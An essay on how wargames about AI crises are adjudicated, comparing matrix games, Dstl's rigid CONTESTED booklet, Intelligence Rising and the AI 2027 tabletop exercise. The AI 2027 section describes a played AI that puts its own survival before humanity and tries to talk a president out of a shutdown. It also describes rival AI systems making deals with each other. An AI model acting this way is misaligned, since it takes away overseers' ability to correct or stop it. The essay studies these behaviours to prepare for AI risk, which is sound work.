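An unmodified target of 7 slightly favours the player. Mouat calls this a "narrative bias" because it helps the story move forward. A facilitator who wants even odds can use one red die and one green, and rule that a 7 fails when the red die is higher. Six of the 36 combinations total 7, and the red die is higher in three of them, so this rule lowers the chance of success to exactly 50%.

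The score can also show how well or badly an action went. In *Kazhdyy Gorod*, rebels who raid an armoury and roll a 7 get away with some rifles. With a double six, they also get machine guns and anti-tank rockets. With a double one, the media obtain footage of the rebels hammering uselessly on a steel door. Each double comes up once in 36 rolls, on average. Mouat's slides in Connections UK's *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* add an "unfortunate success". A facilitator might use this if the hospitals all switched off the system so promptly that the depots' telephone lines collapsed.

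Once a successful argument establishes that something happened, later players can try to reverse it but cannot argue that it didn't happen. The oldest method of choosing between rival arguments is what Engle calls a "sudden death" roll-off. Each player rolls for their own version of events, players who fail drop out, and the last remaining player's version happens.

For small fights, Mouat prefers opposed rolls because they raise the tension. Say the regulator's inspectors try to shut down a server room while the company's staff try to keep it running, and the group gives the inspectors a 72% chance. The inspectors need 6 or more on their roll, and the staff need 5 or less on theirs. If exactly one side succeeds, it wins. Otherwise, both roll again.

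Under this procedure, the inspectors win a round when their own roll succeeds and the staff's roll fails, which happens 52% of the time (0.72 × 0.72). The staff win 8% of the time (0.28 × 0.28), and the other 40% of rounds have no winner. Among rounds with a winner, the inspectors win 87%, well above the group's estimate of 72%. A facilitator who wants the result to match that estimate should have only one side roll, once.

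### Secret actions

To conceal something, a player writes the argument down and hands it to the facilitator. Mouat would allow this only for misdirection that an opponent may run into later, such as the decoy email server full of false documents that Emmanuel Macron's campaign set up before the 2017 French election. In the hospital case, the health service could plant a false stock database to catch whoever might be tampering with the real one.

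The two sets of rules differ on when to roll. In *Kazhdyy Gorod* the player rolls at once, without telling the others what the roll is for, and so knows from the start whether the trap will work. In his later guide, Mouat has the player wait to roll until an opponent triggers the trap, which leaves the player as uncertain as a real defender would be. In both versions, the other players cannot object beforehand. Connections UK warns in its rules that success then depends on the facilitator's judgement alone, and suggests limiting each player to one secret argument per game.

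### Modifiers, probability cards and votes

Adding and subtracting reasons is one way to set the odds, and Mouat now associates it mainly with recreational games. It is fast, and most people understand it immediately. But the facilitator decides how much each reason counts, and everyone else's views on the likelihood matter only as far as the facilitator considers them.

Mouat recommends probability cards for analytical games and high-level policy games. Everyone hears the pros and cons, chooses a card without discussion, and reveals it at the same time as the others. The Game Crafter's *MaGCK Deck 1* (2017) has seven values (0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100%), each with a phrase, such as "almost certainly not" for 10% and "probable" for 50%. The numbers are more useful than the words, since many people would take "probable" to mean well above an even chance. The facilitator combines the cards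 into one figure, and the player rolls percentage dice against it.

Mouat argues for the cards on the grounds that a group judges well only if its members have different information, form their views independently and have a way to combine them. Simultaneous cards preserve the independence that open discussion tends to destroy. Players must also step out of their roles to estimate honestly. Competitive players may "vote for themselves", so the facilitator may have to exclude them from voting on their own arguments. But Dstl, which later built a matrix game with fixed rules for outcomes, warns that the cards can reinforce group-think.

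How the facilitator combines the cards can matter as much as the cards themselves. Mouat prefers the mode (the most common card) or the median (the middle one) to the mean, mostly because they are quicker. When the group broadly agrees, all three come out much the same. Suppose, though, that nine people judge the switch-off order, and four show 90%, three show 30% and two show 10%. The mode is 90%, the median is 30% and the mean is 52%, so the order is very likely to work if the facilitator uses the mode and will probably fail if they use the median. A split like this is worth asking about before anyone rolls, because the five doubters may know something about the software that the other four don't.

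A group can also vote instead of rolling dice. This suits people who refuse to let dice decide a serious matter, or an international workshop with no time to explain the dice. Mouat credits Sue Collins of NATO with much of the work on these voting methods. In a show of hands, everyone should vote together, or the most senior people should vote last to avoid swaying their subordinates. A better version lets people vote "agree", "disagree" or "I'm not sure". If the order passes narrowly with many unsure, Mouat would give it only a slight effect. If it passes narrowly with hardly anyone unsure, it has divided people, and later players can exploit a backlash.

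Voting removes chance from the outcome, however. If all nine people privately thought the order had a 70% chance of success, all nine would probably vote "agree", and it would succeed every time. With cards, it would fail in about three runs out of ten. An exercise meant to prepare a health service for things going wrong needs those failures, so cards and dice are the better choice wherever participants will accept them.

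The facilitator can also decide alone or let the group talk until it agrees. Mouat finds that consensus takes a long time even among professionals, and that an umpire's rulings may make players feel the game is scripted. Because these methods vary, writers classify matrix games differently. Turnitsa's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (2016) treats them as a form of "open adjudication", in which participants talk through the result as a group. The Australian course notes in OpAnalytics' *Adjudication* (2020) call them a consensus method because the players accept the odds that the umpire assigns.

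### Why practitioners like it, and what it demands

Practitioners favour matrix games mainly because they are cheap and widely usable. Connections UK's *Matrix Game SWOT Analysis*, a short list of strengths and weaknesses, describes the format as fast, easy and extremely cheap. A game fits into half a day, needs little more than pen, paper and perhaps a map, and has no complicated rules to learn. The list also recommends the format for work between several agencies. Mouat's guide repeats most of these points almost word for word, so the two documents amount to one body of experience. Both acknowledge that there is little academic research on the format. Dstl at least agrees that matrix games can represent complex problems quickly and flexibly.

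The stronger argument for matrix games is that they can cover subjects nobody knows how to model, such as public trust after an AI failure. In the slides on dice, Mouat calls such contests "unmeasurable" and lists politics, morale, influence and cyber operations as examples. A designer who cannot write a rule for them can still ask six informed people what would happen and why. Mouat adds that players argue about actions and results, not the technical means, so they can discuss a subject such as cyber operations without revealing secrets. Companies and governments rehearsing an AI incident together would presumably value that.

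A matrix game stays fast only because the facilitator cuts discussion short. Turnitsa points out that open discussion takes up every participant's time, whereas an umpire's private deliberation occupies only the umpires. Mouat compares the procedure to a court of law, where each side speaks in turn without interruption. He advises facilitators to tell a senior officer who wants to "dig down" into an interesting point that this is the wrong kind of game for it, and to note the point and return to it afterwards. This keeps the game moving, but five minutes may not be enough for an engineer to explain to a clinician and a lawyer why the stock records matter.

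Much therefore depends on the facilitator, who has to stop players from padding their case with trivial reasons, notice when an objection is really about consequences, keep actions within the time a turn represents, and restrain dominant people without losing the group's goodwill. In a game about an AI crisis, the facilitator must do this for arguments about software, medicine and law within the same half hour. Both Connections UK and Mouat list the need for an experienced facilitator as a drawback. They also warn that a senior figure may dismiss the whole exercise as "just making things up", and that some players never grasp the idea, which is especially damaging in a small group.

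Players also need a good command of the language. George Mason University's *Game Rules Kaliningrad 2018* (2018), the rules of a matrix game about the Baltic region, told players that their effectiveness would depend in large part on "substantive and clearly articulated arguments", along with their grasp of the various interests and their skill at building coalitions. Under the dice rules, an unspoken reason has no effect on the odds. If the engineer in the hospital case speaks English as a third language and doesn't raise the point about the clerks, the order's chance stays at 58% when it should be 42%. Cards reduce this problem a little, since an engineer who cannot phrase the objection in time can still hold up a card showing 30%.

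## Why did Dstl replace free adjudication in its own matrix game?

Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, replaced free adjudication because rulings made on the spot varied too much for its analysts to compare one run with another. It also wanted a game that officials could play during a crisis without a wargaming expert present. Dstl explained the change in *Beyond the Matrix*, a talk from September 2023. The speaker began by praising matrix games for immersing students in an unfolding story and for helping analysts define a problem, identify its variables and draw out expert judgement for later study. The speaker added that good design can solve many of the problems raised in the talk, and that the criticisms apply to matrix games in the form most often encountered by the speaker.

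### How judgement goes wrong during play

The organisers of a matrix game can't prepare data for every action players might try, so a mistake goes uncorrected if nobody in the room notices it. Suppose the blood depots in the hospital case plan their deliveries with software from the same supplier, and the faulty update has damaged that software too. If a player sends extra lorries from the depots and nobody knows about the damage, later turns will build on deliveries that could not have happened.

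The players' expertise also shapes what the game is about, because they write most of its events. If three of the six players are cybersecurity specialists, the hunt for a saboteur could fill every turn while blood stocks hardly come up. Sabotage would then look like the centre of the crisis in the notes, mostly because of who was invited to play.

Most matrix games also give every actor the same number of actions. Over six turns, the company that supplies the forecasting system and a small patients' group would each get six actions, even though the company could change every hospital's orders in an afternoon.

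Facilitators have to rule quickly, and Dstl finds that they judge similar actions differently, even within one game. If a minister makes much the same public statement in the second and fifth turns, but the facilitator accepts one more reason for it in the fifth, the later statement has a better chance of success. An analyst who compares two runs can't easily tell whether the public stayed calm because of a better statement or a more generous ruling. Poor records make this worse, since nobody can work out afterwards which assumptions a result depended on.

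Dstl warns that probability cards can reinforce groupthink, while Mouat recommends them because they protect independent judgement. Both can be right, because players who reveal their cards together have still just heard the same arguments and may have had the same training. Six engineers from one AI company might all show 90% for a software repair because the company's repairs have always worked in testing, so their six estimates would rest on the same assumption.

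Senior and confident speakers can also dominate the discussion. If a top official opens by calling telephone ordering hopeless, a junior nurse who ran last month's telephone drill may say nothing. Dstl has signed the Derby House Principles, a set of commitments on diversity and inclusion in wargaming, and it warns that matrix games can be "quite hostile and unwelcoming". Players must defend their ideas in front of their peers, which is daunting for newcomers and for people from a different background than the rest of the group.

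The adjudicator has more influence than any of the players. Downes-Martin (2011), in *Adjudication: the diabolus in machina of wargaming*, argues that traditional adjudication fails on novel strategic problems, partly because wargamers do not recognise that adjudicators are dominant players. A facilitator who believes that the public panics easily will tend to produce a panic in every run of the hospital case.

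Dstl based its criticisms on designing, playing and watching matrix games, and it gives no figures for how often each fault occurs. Several of the criticisms are plausible because they follow almost directly from the rules, but they don't show how far a typical result is from the truth.

### How CONTESTED works

Dstl began looking for a more repeatable kind of strategic game in 2021 and produced CONTESTED, which it describes as "essentially a Matrix Game with rigid adjudication". The game comes with maps, player boards and four scenarios. Players have their own objectives and different starting conditions, so a great power and a small state need not be equals. A separate operational phase deals with armed conflict.

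Players choose from an extensive list of actions and submit their orders on a form. The adjudicator then looks up each action in an outcomes booklet, which gives its chance of success, its possible impacts and some text describing the result. A novice adjudicator can read this text aloud, and an experienced one can elaborate on it.

Dstl calls the method a "four box" adjudication system, but its slides don't explain the boxes in words. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023), a guide to games about changing people's attitudes and behaviour, notes that an attempt to influence someone may work as intended, have no effect, succeed beyond expectations or backfire. In an invented example, a booklet entry for a minister's statement about the faulty update might give these four results fixed chances of 50%, 25%, 10% and 15%. Every minister in every run would then face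 the same 15% risk of making the panic worse, however well the player argued.

Dstl deliberated over the outcomes at length, consulted subject experts, had the results peer reviewed and playtested them extensively, whereas a matrix game facilitator has only a few minutes to decide an outcome. The action list is meant to lead players beyond their own expertise, so an engineer might notice a legal or diplomatic option. The forms also record what each player ordered, and they probably help people who dislike arguing in public.

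Players still decide what to do, change the situation that everyone else faces, and tell a story together. Users can also inspect and change the numbers in the booklet. But an action that isn't on the list has no entry. If the nurse suggested moving patients to hospitals that never adopted the AI system, the adjudicator would have to refuse, treat it as the nearest listed action, or improvise a ruling, which would be a return to free adjudication.

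### The same error in every run

Fixed odds make runs comparable even when the odds are wrong, but some of the variation that Dstl wanted to remove can help reveal such errors. Suppose the booklet gives any order to switch off an AI system a 70% chance of success, but the true figure is 40% because the designers didn't know that the system held the only record of blood stocks. If a plan needs three such orders to succeed, and their outcomes are independent, the game would give it a 34% chance instead of about 6%. Further runs would not expose the mistake, because they would all use the same booklet. In a series of ordinary matrix games, at least one group might include an engineer who raised the problem, and an analyst could ask why that group's odds were so much lower.

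Dstl says that its prepared outcomes eliminate the risk of bias in on-the-fly adjudication. They remove much of the facilitator's bias but replace it with the designers' assumptions. Several reviewers should catch more errors than one hurried facilitator, and outsiders can criticise a printed number more easily than a ruling nobody wrote down. However, Dstl designed the outcomes to steer play towards some types of situation and away from others. That is sensible in a teaching game, but in an analytical one somebody could mistake that steering for a finding.

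Designers may also adjust odds to keep players interested. The UK Ministry of Defence describes Malign, a card game about hostile influence campaigns, in which players were disappointed when well-constructed campaigns kept failing. The probabilities were well researched, but the designers chose a results table that balanced realism against frustration. Playtesting can show that a game is clear and enjoyable without showing that its odds are right.

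Expert estimates can be overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examines this problem in more than 60,000 judgements of uncertainty by nearly 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. An overconfident estimate does more damage in a booklet than in a single ruling because it affects every run of the game, although reviewers have time to question it.

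Fixing outcomes in advance also takes a lot of work. In another of the handbook's cases, students could finish an educational game about behaviour within an hour, but its scoring took several experts considerable effort. Designers of a booklet on AI incidents would have to repeat much of that work whenever new systems changed what was possible.

Harm chains are also harder to adjudicate because they connect domains. Australian defence researchers made iWarrior, another game in the handbook, as rigid as they could so that it would produce reliable data. They found that no single model could represent all of its cyber, electronic warfare and influence actions, so cyber players attacked targets with security levels from one to five, while influence players tried to shift the beliefs of particular communities. A hospital version would also need a rule for how many operations must be cancelled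 before people stop believing the minister, and no specialist in a single domain could supply that number.

### How practitioners defend judgement

Several American wargamers had defended judgement a year and a half before Dstl's talk, at a US Naval War College event summarised by Burns, Berbrick and colleagues (2022) in *War Gaming Research Forum*. Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, an American research organisation, recommended matrix-style debate for exploratory topics, much as Mouat does for subjects that nobody can measure. Sepinsky added that debate lets everybody hear the reasons for a ruling and can uncover relationships that no model contains. The second point is a good argument for using debate in games about AI crises, since a booklet cannot include a connection that its designers never thought of.

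Sepinsky also argued that better models of outcomes do little to make a game more accurate, because players' inability to predict their own future decisions is a larger source of error. This argument is less convincing for the hospital case, where how long the repair takes largely determines which decisions the ministers face.

Pete Pellegrino, who leads wargame adjudication at the college, told the forum that expert judgement also follows rules, but that these are internal and each person builds them from experience. That partly supports Dstl, whose booklet puts such rules in writing so that others can check them. But Pellegrino also warned that if you concentrate on the results of adjudication instead of the players' decisions, you have "your eye on the wrong ball". Mouat (2025) likewise gives people and decisions as the purpose of adjudication. This defence of free adjudication works well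 when a sponsor wants to see how officials reason under pressure, but it doesn't help a sponsor who wants to know whether the switch-off order would work. Even decisions are hard to compare when different rulings have put each group in a different situation.

A better matrix game may also solve part of the problem, as Dstl's caveat suggests. RAND developed the Information Warfighter Exercise for the US Marine Corps, and the UK Ministry of Defence describes it in its handbook. In this exercise, judges score an action's difficulty and the quality of its planning before the debate. Each side then gives three reasons, and the judges adjust their scores. A difficult action can therefore keep a low chance of success even if the opponents argue badly, and players don't need a list of permitted actions. But the judges may still not know the stock records.

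### Rules first, then discussion

Dstl's Colin Marston led the team that developed the *Influence Wargaming Handbook*, according to the UK Ministry of Defence, and it appeared two months before *Beyond the Matrix*. Even so, the handbook does not recommend rigid adjudication as a general solution. It warns that expert judgement tends to be opaque and inconsistent, but also that wargamers have not yet developed rules for influence that people can trust. It says that quantifying influence typically makes results more consistent, "not necessarily more accurate", and advises designers against doing so without validated formulae.

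The handbook therefore recommends using several methods of adjudication and comparing the results. Matrix games are particularly useful at the start of a project, when analysts are deciding which factors a later game should include. The handbook expresses doubts about using them for more than that, because they usually allow only one action per turn, which cannot represent several activities that work together.

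For influence games, the handbook favours "deliberative adjudication", in which rules produce a provisional result and the participants then discuss it and decide the final one. The UK's Strategic Command used this method in a game about an overseas country. The adjudicators traced an action's effects through a diagram that linked factors such as local poverty, violent incidents and each actor's budget. Subject experts then debated the result and could also change the diagram.

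In the hospital case, the booklet might give the switch-off order a 70% chance. The engineer tells the group about the stock records, the group lowers the figure to 40%, and a notetaker writes down both figures and the reason for the change. Analysts can still compare runs using the booklet's figure, and the gap between the two figures shows them where specialists think the designers went wrong. But the discussion takes time and gives senior people another chance to dominate. Asking for written comments before anyone speaks would reduce that risk.

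### CONTESTED since 2023

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, has hosted a nuclear version of CONTESTED for people early in their careers. RUSI's *Wargaming Insights from UK PONI-Dstl Event for Early Career Professionals* describes one event in which three teams started from the same scenario and reached three distinct outcomes. RUSI attributes this to the players' diversity of thought. The result suggests that fixed odds don't predetermine the outcome, but luck may account for some of the difference, and three games are too few to separate its effect from that of the players' thinking.

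RUSI advertised further sessions with application deadlines in January 2025 and July 2026, and neither required wargaming experience. But Dstl facilitators took part in the event RUSI reported on, so that event did not test whether sponsors can run CONTESTED without gaming experts.

Dstl has since removed the facilitator from a simpler game. In September 2026 it launched a boxed version of Defending Defender, about the struggle to shape public opinion after a British warship sailed past Crimea in 2021. An instructor ran the prototype and awarded extra dice for a strong narrative, but people can play the new version without an instructor. It lasts about 45 minutes and deals with a single, well-documented incident.

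Dstl kept human adjudicators for a game on a broader subject. RUSI's *Wargaming Climate Change* describes a 2024 game in which teams representing global powers dealt with environmental change and international competition up to 2045. Each turn covered a year, and Dstl's adjudicators reviewed every action before updating the map and setting the scene for the next turn.

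## How does free play work when players may propose anything?

In free play, each team chooses its own actions, an adjudicator works out their combined effect, and the next turn starts from the result. Dstl's climate game followed much the same cycle. A free-play adjudicator has to judge whatever actions the players propose, without a matrix game's debate or CONTESTED's booklet to help.

Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe how a turn went in an early form of Intelligence Rising:

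1. The teams negotiate with each other.
2. Each team gives the facilitator its private actions.
3. The teams announce their public actions.
4. The facilitator decides what happens, sometimes with the help of a random number generator.
5. The facilitator tells individual teams what only they should know, and tells everyone the rest in a "world update" that opens the next turn.

A game had four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. Players pursued their roles' goals within realistic limits, but Avin and colleagues did not want them to be too cautious. Their rule of thumb is that one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening in reality. If four teams each take two actions per turn for six turns, about five of the 48 actions should be surprising. If every player always did the most predictable thing, the game would be less realistic, because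 real governments sometimes act unpredictably.

### What the adjudicator has to work out

Suppose the hospital case has four teams, and on the second evening each hands in one order. The health ministry announces that the fault is purely technical and nearly over. The AI system's supplier sends out a repair. The hospitals' managers, who have lost faith in the system, secretly tell their staff to order blood by telephone from midnight. The foreign government loads a plane with blood and offers to send it.

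In a matrix game, the facilitator would settle each of these before hearing the next. In free play, all four take effect on the same night. The adjudicator might reason that the repaired system forecasts demand from the orders hospitals enter, and that hospitals stop entering orders after midnight. The system then shows no demand for blood. Some depots trust the telephone calls, while others trust the system and keep their lorries at home. The shortage gets worse, although the company and the managers both carried out sensible plans as intended.

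An adjudicator who didn't know where the system gets its data would probably have ruled that the repair and the telephone orders both worked. The shortage would have ended that night, and the players would never have learned that the two plans conflicted.

To make such rulings, the adjudicator has to track information that no player can see in full: the real cause of the fault, what each team knows, which secret orders are still under way, and how much money, staff and goodwill each team has left. The adjudicator also has to spot which actions affect each other while the players wait. Eight actions in a turn make 28 possible pairs, and twenty make 190, though in most pairs neither action affects the other.

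A single ruling can also set the course of the game. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* (2025) describes an Intelligence Rising game in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator ruled that this raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. An hour into the game, two nuclear powers were close to a confrontation. The ruling is plausible, since China would have less to lose from a war that destroyed factories it could no longer buy from. But another moderator might have ruled that China would spend the next few years building its own factories, and the twelve players would have faced a trade dispute instead.

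### Intelligence Rising before it had rules

The game grew out of a role-play in July 2017 between Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The role-play "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's short history of the game. Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher revised the exercise over the next two years. By early 2020 the project had held more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 participants.

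Players in these early games usually chose their own roles, which ranged from presidents and generals to robotics companies, universities and the United Nations. They could attempt anything they had time for. Sometimes the facilitator met each player beforehand for 15 to 30 minutes to discuss their role and the questions that interested them.

The results depended heavily on what Avin and colleagues call the facilitator's "world model", meaning the facilitator's understanding of how AI, companies and governments behave. They tried to keep it sound by following research on AI and AI strategy. They also held a debrief right after play, in which the facilitator revealed any hidden facts and the players recorded rulings they disagreed with. Avin and colleagues consider the debrief crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. But it comes too late to change the game,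 and players can catch an error only if one of them knows better than the facilitator.

In one game in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, and the facilitator determined both technological progress and the effects of the players' actions. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, though nobody had calculated that figure from a model of the economy that players could inspect. Most people were content because of social services such as a universal basic income. Several sources had told the *New York Times* that AGI existed, but their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

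A single game often touched on five or more subjects, such as espionage, chip supply, unemployment and religion. The designers struggled to find patterns because hardly any two games had the same roles, starting point or kinds of action.

### What the designers fixed in 2019

At a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019, a larger group of designers turned the role-play into a structured game. The table compares the two forms, based on *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* and *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*.

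| Part of the game | Before the workshop | After the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Almost any, usually the players' choice | Four teams, two for states and two for technology companies |
| Policy actions | Anything, as often as time allowed | Anything, but only two per team per turn |
| AI research | The facilitator decided what progress followed | Teams assign researchers to a fixed "technology tree" |
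| Resources | No fixed measures | Numbers for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget |
| Results of policy actions | The facilitator's judgement | The facilitator's judgement, with the teams' resources as a guide |

A technology tree is a chart of technologies in which earlier ones unlock later ones. In the version that Avin and colleagues describe, the teams were the American and Chinese governments, Alphabet and Tencent, with two players each. Every team had a limited supply of AI "talent", which it could spend on research or on new products, openly or in secret. It rolled one die for each unit of talent it assigned to a project, so assigning more talent improved its chance of success. A number called "world chaos" represented general instability, including the risk that excitement about AI would distract governments from problems such as inequality.

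Policy actions stayed open-ended, but each team could take only two per turn. A government could sign a treaty, take over an AI laboratory or send its navy to Taiwan, though not all three in the same turn. The designers wanted this limit to make attention scarce, as it is for real leaders. It also helped the facilitator, who received eight policy actions a turn from four teams instead of perhaps twenty. All teams committed to their actions before they learned what the others had chosen, and the facilitator then resolved everything at once.

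Adjudication of AI research became largely rigid, while adjudication of diplomacy, war and regulation stayed mostly free. This division is reasonable because the designers most wanted to explore AI research, and researchers can at least argue about which technologies depend on which others. Nobody has a comparable chart for political reactions, such as how a parliament responds to a secret treaty.

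According to CSER, adding rules made games more consistent, let a wider range of people take a full part, and reduced the expertise needed to run a game. However, two of the five versions that CSER lists are still free-form role-plays, one for large groups and the other for AI researchers and senior decision-makers. CSER does not explain why these two stayed free-form, but the choice fits the reasons for adding rules to the others. A student who has never thought about what the head of an AI laboratory can do needs a chart and a budget, but someone who has worked in a laboratory may find them a nuisance.

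The rules also caused problems. As AI progressed during a game, the number of research options grew quickly, and players felt overwhelmed. Some chose at random, some took the first target that seemed good enough, and others fixed on one distant technology. Avin and colleagues think real decision-makers might have the same difficulty if AI speeds up AI research. Other players ignored the chart and proposed new products or founded new organisations, so the facilitator again had to decide what happened. The designers have since simplified how facilitators resolve such unusual actions.

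The technology tree also contains the designers' own assumptions, as Dstl's booklet does. The most important is that AI advances quickly enough to transform society within the period of the game. Avin and colleagues chose this assumption partly because it makes better drama and partly because decision-makers need to prepare if it proves true. They point it out in every debrief.

Even with these rules, a full game lasts four to five hours and an abbreviated one about three, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had worked hard on a shorter version, but "it just doesn't work". The team finds the board game more instructive than the online one.

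### What facilitators saw in 43 games

Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Alexander Saeri collected the facilitators' experience in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, published as a preprint in 2024 and in the journal *Futures* in 2025. A specialist in drawing out expert judgement asked the three senior facilitators a structured set of questions. They looked back on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total, or a little over four and a half hours each on average.

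Intelligence Rising players tend to know something about AI or government already. CSER mentions games with successive groups of doctoral students in AI and sessions at leading AI laboratories. The twelve players in Paris were former officials, academics and AI researchers.

Several storylines recurred. Players negotiated international agreements on AI that then came under strain. Cybersecurity was often critical to who led in AI, and unexpected crises could completely change the direction of a game. The facilitators also saw that racing made the world less stable, that the interests of companies and their home governments were hard to reconcile, and that AI abilities could change very fast.

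Avin and colleagues noticed some of the same patterns in the first structured games. In almost all of them, players kept putting all the resources they could spare into more advanced AI, even after earlier advances had caused trouble. Players reached agreements more easily when they began cooperating early, or when everyone recognised a common danger such as an unsafe system close to completion.

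The players' and facilitators' contributions to these storylines are hard to separate. Players decide whether to keep racing, since they choose where to put their researchers. But whether an agreement survives a secret violation depends partly on whether the facilitator lets the other side discover the violation. The three facilitators were also recalling games whose outcomes they had helped decide.

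Intelligence Rising has a limitation for anyone who wants to examine a harm chain. The study warns that supply chain disruptions and cyber incidents come up often, but the game's focus on grand strategy leaves no room to explore them in detail. In a turn that covers two years, the whole hospital case might take up one sentence of a world update, perhaps as the result of somebody's cyber power. A group that wanted to know how the blood shortage turned into a diplomatic crisis would need turns of a few hours or days.

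### The AI 2027 exercise

The AI Futures Project's exercise uses shorter turns and more roles. The project is a non-profit forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems help to build their successors and become superhuman by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, one disastrous and one not, and the exercise lets people play out others. The project reports in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* that participants have found the exercise useful for forming their own view of how AI will develop.

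*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event page from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, outlines a typical session. It starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months. A session of three to four hours allows six to eight turns at most, covering six months to two years of simulated time.

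The facilitator, called "Reality", plays everyone who is not at the table, settles contested actions, and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Players try to behave as the real actors would, given what those actors know and want, because the aim is to construct the most plausible future they can. The early Intelligence Rising differed slightly in that players were asked for an unlikely action now and then.

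Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, played in a five-hour session with eleven other people. *Why this former OpenAI researcher thinks it's time to start gaming out AI's future* (Goldman, 2025) lists roles including the US president and chief of staff, the branches of the American government, China's government and AI companies, Taiwan, NATO, the leading Western AI company and its rivals, safety teams inside and outside the companies, the public and press, and the AI systems themselves.

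In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler explains that a dice roll decided the values of the AI he played, because nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as their developers want. His AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival before doing right by humanity if the two conflicted. It became more capable each round, including at training even stronger systems. Other players asked it for advice on superintelligence, apparently without knowing about the dice roll.

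During play, a second person unexpectedly joined as a rogue AI in Chinese hands. This led to the lesson that surprised Adler most, that the main struggle might be among AI systems competing and making deals with each other. Adler told Goldman that people should therefore monitor the messages AI agents exchange. The advice is sensible regardless of the game, but a session with only one AI player could not have produced it, so the choice of roles partly determined what participants learned.

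The AI role also creates a problem for the facilitator that no other role does. A former official can judge fairly well what a president might do, but Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than those of a real superintelligence. If the AI player tries to talk the president out of a shutdown, the facilitator has to assume how persuasive such a system would be, rather than go by how persuasive Adler is. Overestimating this lets the AI win every game, while underestimating it teaches the players that they can relax.

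The two games also handle AI progress differently. In Intelligence Rising, it depends on how teams assign their researchers and on dice rolls. In the AI 2027 exercise, according to Adler, AI abilities grow at the pace of the published forecast. The facilitator therefore doesn't have to decide how fast AI advances, but every session relies on the forecast. Critics complained in 2025 that the forecast underestimated limits from hardware, energy and regulation. Adler replied that the exercise helps people understand which actions would matter in such a world, even if the dates aren't exactly right.

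### Moving the format to another field

Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* shows how easily others can adapt the AI 2027 exercise. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, first ran the exercise once unchanged to learn how it worked. It then wrote an animal welfare scenario, tried that at a conference, and revised it for a session in Warsaw in September 2025, where nineteen leaders of the animal movement played four rounds over three hours.

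The organisers matched roles to what people already knew. Pairs of players represented governments, AI laboratories, meat companies, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, funders and the media. Everybody received a preparation packet by email. The printed materials included a set of probability cards for each player, so the group probably helped judge the odds, as in some matrix games.

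The scenario began in January 2029, when China introduced an AI system for managing caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. When the European Union refused the chicken on regulatory grounds, the Chinese players offered a cage-free version. The American players banned cultivated meat in the first round, which stopped the industry in the United States while it grew elsewhere.

One chain of events connected AI, employment and animal welfare. Advocates organised a strike by vegan employees of a large AI company over the use of its technology in farming, and it worked briefly. After the second round, news came that American laboratories had built AGI. The company could now replace the strikers, and the US government ordered it to fire them. An animal advocate planning a campaign alone might well have counted on sympathetic staff at AI companies without asking how long they would have bargaining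 power.

The game could not show whether AGI would really make the strikers replaceable within months, because that depends on AI and labour markets. The announcement of AGI appears in the scenario outline, not in the list of players' actions, which suggests that the organisers had planned it. If so, a scripted event ended a strike that the players had started through free play.

Free play also let the players drift away from animal welfare, the subject of the game. Much of the action concerned the race between the United States and China, and every run ended with the two countries close to war and animal welfare forgotten. Some participants took this as a warning that familiar campaign methods would fail. Sentient Futures more cautiously describes the results as a starting point for discussion, and would require more of the actions to deal with animals if it ran the game again. It also points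 out that the game was limited by the players' ability to think like their characters. For example, a pair of animal advocates who have never worked in government may find it easier to start a trade war than to imagine how officials would try to stop it.

### When one person has to decide everything

Each time designers remove a rule from free play, the adjudicator has another judgement to make. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by a game designer, describes an extreme case. In early 2026 the designer attended a trial in Berkeley of D. Scott Phoenix's The Endgame, in which about 40 people played AI companies, investors, the Chinese government, the public and others over three rounds. The game had no resource system. A team could release a new AI model or launch a cyberattack by declaring it, and the only limits were imagination, the character's motives and the game master's discretion.

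The designer liked the idea but found that players could not tell what the game master would allow. They didn't know whether a team could build new chip factories in the Texas desert, or whether it could also do something else in the same turn. Three people playing "The Public" had little to do for two rounds except complain, and then attempted a coup against the US government that the game never resolved. Players who are unsure what is allowed may well propose less than the rules permit, because guessing wrong in front of 40 people is embarrassing.

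The designer's remedy is to limit actions by five resources: chip fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. These limits would settle whether a team has the resources for an action, but often not whether the action would work. In the hospital case, a budget could show that the ministry has enough money to hire telephone clerks, but not that the repaired system would wrongly treat telephone ordering as a lack of demand.

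Secrecy strengthens the adjudicator's position further. When the managers in the hospital case secretly switch to the telephone, only the adjudicator can connect their order with the company's repair. Matrix game rules discourage secret actions, but private actions are a normal part of every turn in Intelligence Rising.

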